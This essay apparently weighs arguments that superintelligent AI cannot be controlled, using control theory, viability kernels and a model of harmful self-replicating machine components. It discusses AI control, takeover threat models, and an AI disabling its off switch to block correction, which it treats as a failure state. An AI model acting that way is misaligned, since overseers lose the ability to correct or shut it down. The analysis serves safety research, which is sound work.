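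A thermostat that acts only after the temperature has drifted can still keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees. Suppose the room loses at most 1 degree an hour, and every half hour the thermostat checks the temperature and turns on a strong heater if it is below 19. In the worst case, the reading is exactly 19, so the heater stays off and the room cools to 18.5 before the next check. The safe range is wide enough to allow this drift.

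Yampolskiy's second argument is a proof that nobody can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that this proof does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to be useful.

To confine a system, we only need to predict that it will stay out of unsafe states. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but knows that a bishop that starts on a white square will never land on a black one. The white squares are an invariant set for that bishop, and the beginner can rely on this without understanding the grandmaster's plans. For an AI, the hard part is finding limits as dependable as the rules of chess.

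### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car responds when a passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for orders, and may stop at a gym because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise.

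His proof against explicit control is a version of the liar paradox. Someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to carry out an order, so no AI can obey every order.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only perfect obedience. The car can stay on the road however it responds to "Disobey!" The motorway example even suggests that perfect obedience and safety conflict, because the most obedient of the four cars stops in traffic. An engineer can avoid the paradox by having the car accept only orders from a fixed list, such as "slow down" and "pull over".

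Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the result as holding "under degenerate conditions". They note that the same proof applies to explicit control over any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to self-control. If the proof ruled out safe AI, it would also rule out safe human agents, such as taxi drivers.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments against delegated control does concern safety. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that such an AI would serve some greatly altered future humanity, and that present people aren't safe as long as the AI's values differ from theirs. This assumes that a difference in values will take the world out of the safe set. The assumption is plausible for an unrestrained AI, which is the case he discusses. It fails for an agent with a working spending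 limit, because the agent can't overspend, whatever its values are.

That leaves implicit and aligned control, which Yampolskiy describes as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. One reader of a summary by von Wendt and Ellen objected that Yampolskiy doesn't support his claim that nothing between the extremes can work, and complained that the arguments depend on unusual meanings of words. Linda Linsefors thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of results from other fields. Both criticisms seem fair. The paradox is a weak argument, and Yampolskiy has better reasons for pessimism.

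### Safety with certainty

His demand for 100% safety applies to confinement itself. He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, and that this isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

Brcic and Yampolskiy are right that a proof about a model can never give complete certainty about the physical world, because people don't know that world's axioms. The same is true of proofs about bridges and aircraft. But Yampolskiy goes too far when he says that nobody can show a non-deterministic system to be always safe. Suppose an agent chooses its purchases by rolling dice, and every payment goes through a program that enforces a 50-dollar limit. The proof that the agent can't overspend is the same as it would be for a deterministic agent.

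Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that probabilistic guarantees are attainable and ask how much is enough. Yampolskiy's paper is stricter, and he writes that with existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". But the probability of extinction can vary, even though extinction itself is all or nothing. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, while a risk of 0.01% a year adds up to about 1%. High stakes justify demanding a very low risk, and they make the difference between those two totals more important. Yampolskiy seems to agree by the end of the paper, where he writes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

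His reasons for doubting that partial control will work in practice are more serious:

- Every safety method has vulnerabilities once somebody formalises it enough to analyse it, and each patch can introduce new ones.
- A general-purpose AI gives attackers unlimited options, and they need only one that works.
- If the AI can act through any device, AI safety requires perfect security for all current and future devices and software, and even good security is rare.
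- A mechanism that controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would need a controlled superintelligence before they could build one.

The last point assumes that a limit must be as intelligent as whatever it limits, and the bishop's rule is a counterexample. The other points are a real challenge to confinement. They are generalisations from experience with computer security, and the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September 2026 fits them well, but they don't prove that every mechanism must fail. Yampolskiy grants that people can verify a noughts-and-crosses program and that such a program is safe in every sense. His case for pessimism depends on how much of the machinery around a powerful AI could be that simple, which is an open question.

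Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a proof of impossibility would have to show that an AI cannot modify itself many times with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". This standard lies between certainty and mere improvement, and it is the right one because it allows some risk but also counts the risk from later rounds. As the sums of risks in the section on disturbances showed, a system can meet it only if its risk per round falls fast enough. Yampolskiy's formal argument concerns 100% certainty, so it doesn't rule this out.

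### Machines that maintain themselves

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen, who publishes as Remmelt, make an argument that does target long-run confinement. In *Limits to Control* (2025), Remmelt uses Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition of control as influencing a system to achieve a desired subset of states. He counts an AI as safe if the conditions it causes stay within the range humans need to survive, so the safe set consists of ranges of temperature, air quality and so on. The state has to stay in that set forever in theory, and for hundreds of years in practice.

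The argument concerns what Remmelt calls fully autonomous AI, an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning and maintains itself without people or any other organic life. It runs as follows:

1. Such machinery has to replace its worn parts and keeps learning new code, so its components keep changing.
2. A control system detects effects, models them, compares them with what it is trying to achieve and makes corrections. It can track only some of the effects that the components have on the world.
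3. Some of the effects it misses help the components that cause them to last longer or multiply. Those components become more common, as in natural selection.
4. Machines and people need different surroundings. Making computer chips, for example, takes extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. Changes that help the machinery to spread therefore tend to make the Earth less habitable.
5. Holding back this process takes more control than any system can have.
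6. Conditions eventually leave the range in which people can live.

These steps don't require the AI to be hostile, or even to start with the wrong goals. If they are correct, the viability kernel is empty once such machinery exists, so pointing out that safety doesn't require full controllability doesn't answer the argument. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory of the same name, concludes that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence is not to build it.

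Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarizes the argument without taking a position on whether it is true. In the discussion that followed, people on both sides identified the fifth step as the main crux. That step applies the tug-of-war inequality b > a to a whole planet, stating that the control needed is "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available to any system".

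When a reader asked where to find the proof, which the summary had left out, the reply was that there is no point in moving on to the formal reasoning without first spending time on the argument's structure and premises. *Limits to Control* lists impossibility theorems among the things the field aims to discover and verify. Proving the inequality would require measuring the control needed and the control available on the same scale, and showing that more is always needed than is available. The limits on prediction and measurement in the second step show only that the control available is finite.

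**Do errors compound?** Another reader in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough* accepted that small errors are nearly inevitable but saw no reason to expect them to build up until the system fails. People run many complicated systems with very low failure rates. An AI could also stay well within its abilities and devote resources to backups to cancel errors as they arise.

A simple model shows what this disagreement depends on. Let p be the share of components that carry a harmful change, and suppose that p is small. In each round, these components multiply faster than the rest by a fraction s, checks remove a fraction c of them, and copying errors add a new share m. Then

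next p = (1 + s)(1 − c)p + m.

Suppose harmful components have a 10% advantage (s = 0.1), new errors affect one component in a thousand (m = 0.001), and the checks catch 20% of harmful components each round (c = 0.2). The harmful share p then levels off at about 0.8%. If the checks catch only 5%, p keeps growing and eventually doubles about every 16 rounds. Incomplete control can therefore produce a stable outcome if the checks remove harmful changes faster than selection spreads them and the remaining share is within the safe set.

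The defenders' best answer is that c isn't the same for all changes, because selection favours whatever the checks miss. If one harmful kind of component escapes every check and has the same 10% advantage, it can grow from a billionth of the total to half of it in roughly 200 rounds. One participant wrote that control fails in the places that intelligence overlooked, and gave the example of Boeing, where a door came off an aircraft in flight even though two earlier crashes had already led to more attention to safety.

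The Boeing case shows that good controls sometimes fail, which the critics don't dispute. The theory holds only if there is a lasting blind spot for changes that both spread and do harm, even after people or machines have started to look for them. The same participant argued that AI differs from earlier engineering because learning about an aircraft makes it easier to control, whereas an AI is itself learning, so the number of unknown factors may never fall. This is a good reason to expect the problem to be hard, but it doesn't establish that the blind spot is permanent.

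Engineers could also try to reduce m through better copying. In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, Remmelt recalled a physicist who insisted that very good error-correcting code would solve everything. Defenders of the theory accept that such codes work very reliably on individual bits and that backups work well in aeronautics, but they reply that an aircraft's software isn't constantly changing, whereas a learning system changes its code by design. An error-correcting code can restore the previous version, but it can't determine whether a new version is safe.

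Another objection is that almost anything possible will happen in infinite time, so a proof that relies on infinity would have little bearing on the next few centuries. Petillo answered that the arguments he was summarising don't assume infinite time, or periods too long to matter. In the model, the time the undetected component needs depends on its advantage, s. If s were 0.1% instead of 10%, it would need about 20,000 rounds. The theory doesn't support a figure of hundreds of years without estimates of s and the length of a round.

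*Designing for perpetual control* compares lasting safety to a perpetual motion machine. It quotes a 2024 remark by Yampolskiy that computer scientists are promising a "perpetual safety device" for software that rewrites itself indefinitely. Its question is whether a machine that keeps modifying itself must eventually end up on an unsafe path if only a tiny fraction of possible paths are safe.

A system with few safe paths must become unsafe if it chooses among all its paths at random, but a rule can pick out the safe paths however rare they are, as the cart's rule u = −x − v does. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks, because nobody has found a law for safety like the conservation of energy. Even that law only rules out a machine that does work without a supply of energy, and a thermostat can hold a room's temperature for as long as the heater has fuel.

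One commenter replied that humanity is a perpetual learning machine too, so the same logic would apply to it. Petillo answers this kind of comparison by arguing that people depend on the living world, so damage to it hurts them and pushes them to change course. A self-sufficient machine population would lack that pressure. This difference is real and explains why such machines might not protect the biosphere, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to.

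Another commenter suggested that if people can work out that an AI won't stay aligned, an aligned AI can work it out too and would shut itself down. A defender replied that this assumes the AI is aligned to begin with, stays aligned long enough to reach that conclusion, and has no other goals that would lead it to keep running.

The theory applies only to machinery that no longer needs people, a narrower scope than its conclusion suggests. While AI depends on mines, factories and power stations that people run, people still have strong control inputs, and the argument doesn't show that they must lose control. Anyone who finds it convincing could therefore treat self-sufficiency as the boundary of the viability kernel and refuse to build anything that would cross it.

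### Control without controlling the AI

Yampolskiy, Landry and Remmelt all treat control as something that people exercise over the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* instead starts from what people want and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal can be one desired state of the world or a set of them. Keeping an office between 18 and 22 degrees is such a goal, and it is a controlled invariance problem.

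This definition requires that people can still get food, shelter and whatever else they care about, not that they control AI systems. Controlling an AI wouldn't be enough to secure those things, just as a farmer with a great harvest stays hungry if he can't cook. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

Control in this sense still differs from safety in two ways. First, the definition excludes goals that are certain to be met anyway, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, however reliable it is. For the same reason, the decaying system is safe without being under anyone's control. Second, the definition leaves the meaning of "reliably" to the context. Equipment can meet a goal of 95% uptime while spending 18 days a year outside its permitted range, which would be unacceptable if people could breathe only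 within that range.

The definition avoids Yampolskiy's paradox and his control-theory argument, because it doesn't require perfect obedience or the ability to steer the system to every state. It doesn't resolve his doubts about security, because an AI that nobody controls is still a disturbance that people have to counter.

### What staying in a region gives up

The claim that safety demands less than full control is most convincing when a state has to meet few requirements to count as safe. Remmelt's minimum definition counts every condition in which humans survive. That includes a world where machines feed and house people and decide everything for them, which most people would want to exclude from the safe set.

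They can do so by adding constraints, but each one may shrink the kernel, and constraints that are easy to meet separately can conflict. Yampolskiy writes that humanity will be "either protected or respected, but not both". In viability terms, he claims that no state allows both constraints to hold forever. He doesn't prove this, but a proof only that people can be protected wouldn't refute it.

People may also change their minds about which states are acceptable. The 25-state cart without a motor is safe in its five states of rest. But if people later decide to keep position 4 clear, a cart parked there has no way to leave. With a motor of strength 1, it can back up to position 3 and stop there in two steps. The parked cart needs the motor only after the rule changes.

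To be able to correct a system, people must therefore be able to steer it to some extent. Let K be the region in which they keep the system now, and let S₁, …, Sₘ be the regions they might want to switch to. For every state in K and every Sᵢ, there must be an input that takes the system from that state into the viability kernel of Sᵢ and keeps it in K until it arrives.

If K is the only option on the list, the requirement is controlled invariance. If the list contains every state in K, inputs must be able to take the system from any state in K to any other and hold it there, which is more than free movement within K. Realistic lists are between these extremes. A list of "off", "slower" and "last month's version" requires far less control than Yampolskiy's entire configuration space would.

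If people must always be able to correct the system, the safe set has to exclude states in which they no longer can. An AI that has disabled its off switch is then already in the failure set, even if it has done no other harm. The mathematics of viability still applies, because the requirement is still to stay in a region. But people must now have some control over the system in every state of that region, and the analysis must treat anything the AI could do to block correction as a disturbance.

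Part of the argument from control theory does apply to safety. If no input can affect something people may want to correct, such as an AI's final goals, that lack of control is a safety problem. It may be tolerable if they can switch the AI off and train another.

Writers who disagree about much else want people to keep the ability to change course. Yampolskiy wants an "undo" button for whatever path people choose. Brcic and Yampolskiy call a state catastrophic if the system cannot return from it to the desired subset of states, and they hold that a safe system must remain open to information from humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* requires that people be able to reset their goals as well as set them, because circumstances and desires change.

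Correction also carries risks. Yampolskiy warns that a badly implemented correction mechanism can become a backdoor, and that people in charge of an AI may give malevolent orders. Designers can reduce these risks by making some corrections easier than others. For example, any operator might be able to lower an agent's spending limit at once, while raising it would take two signatures. Designers can also permit only a short list of corrections, which is harder to abuse than the power to put the system into any state.

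### The arguments compared

The table includes the containment proof from the previous section, because it also concerns staying in a safe set.

| Argument | Property it denies | Effect on safety | Premise still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability in control theory (Yampolskiy) | Moving the system to every state | None by itself | That the uncontrolled part leaves the safe set, or is something people will need to correct |
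| The order "Disobey!" (Yampolskiy) | Obedience to every order | None | That safety requires obeying contradictory orders |
| Regulators that act on their own error (Ashby, quoted by Yampolskiy) | Holding a variable at one exact value | None if the safe range is wide enough | That the acceptable range is too narrow |
| Unpredictability (Yampolskiy) | Predicting every decision | None if people can limit what the decisions do | That no dependable limits exist |
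| No 100% safety (Yampolskiy) | Certainty that a real system stays safe | Rules out certainty but allows low risk | That no attainable risk is low enough |
| Every safety method has flaws (Yampolskiy) | Lasting confinement in practice | Rules out lasting safety if it holds without exception | That it holds even for very simple mechanisms |
| Undecidability of containment (Alfonseca and colleagues) | One flawless checker for all programs | Rules out that checker but allows proofs for particular programs | That developers can't restrict themselves to systems they can check |
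| Convergence (Landry and Remmelt) | Keeping the Earth habitable once machines are self-sufficient | Rules out long-run safety with such machines | That the control needed always exceeds the control available |
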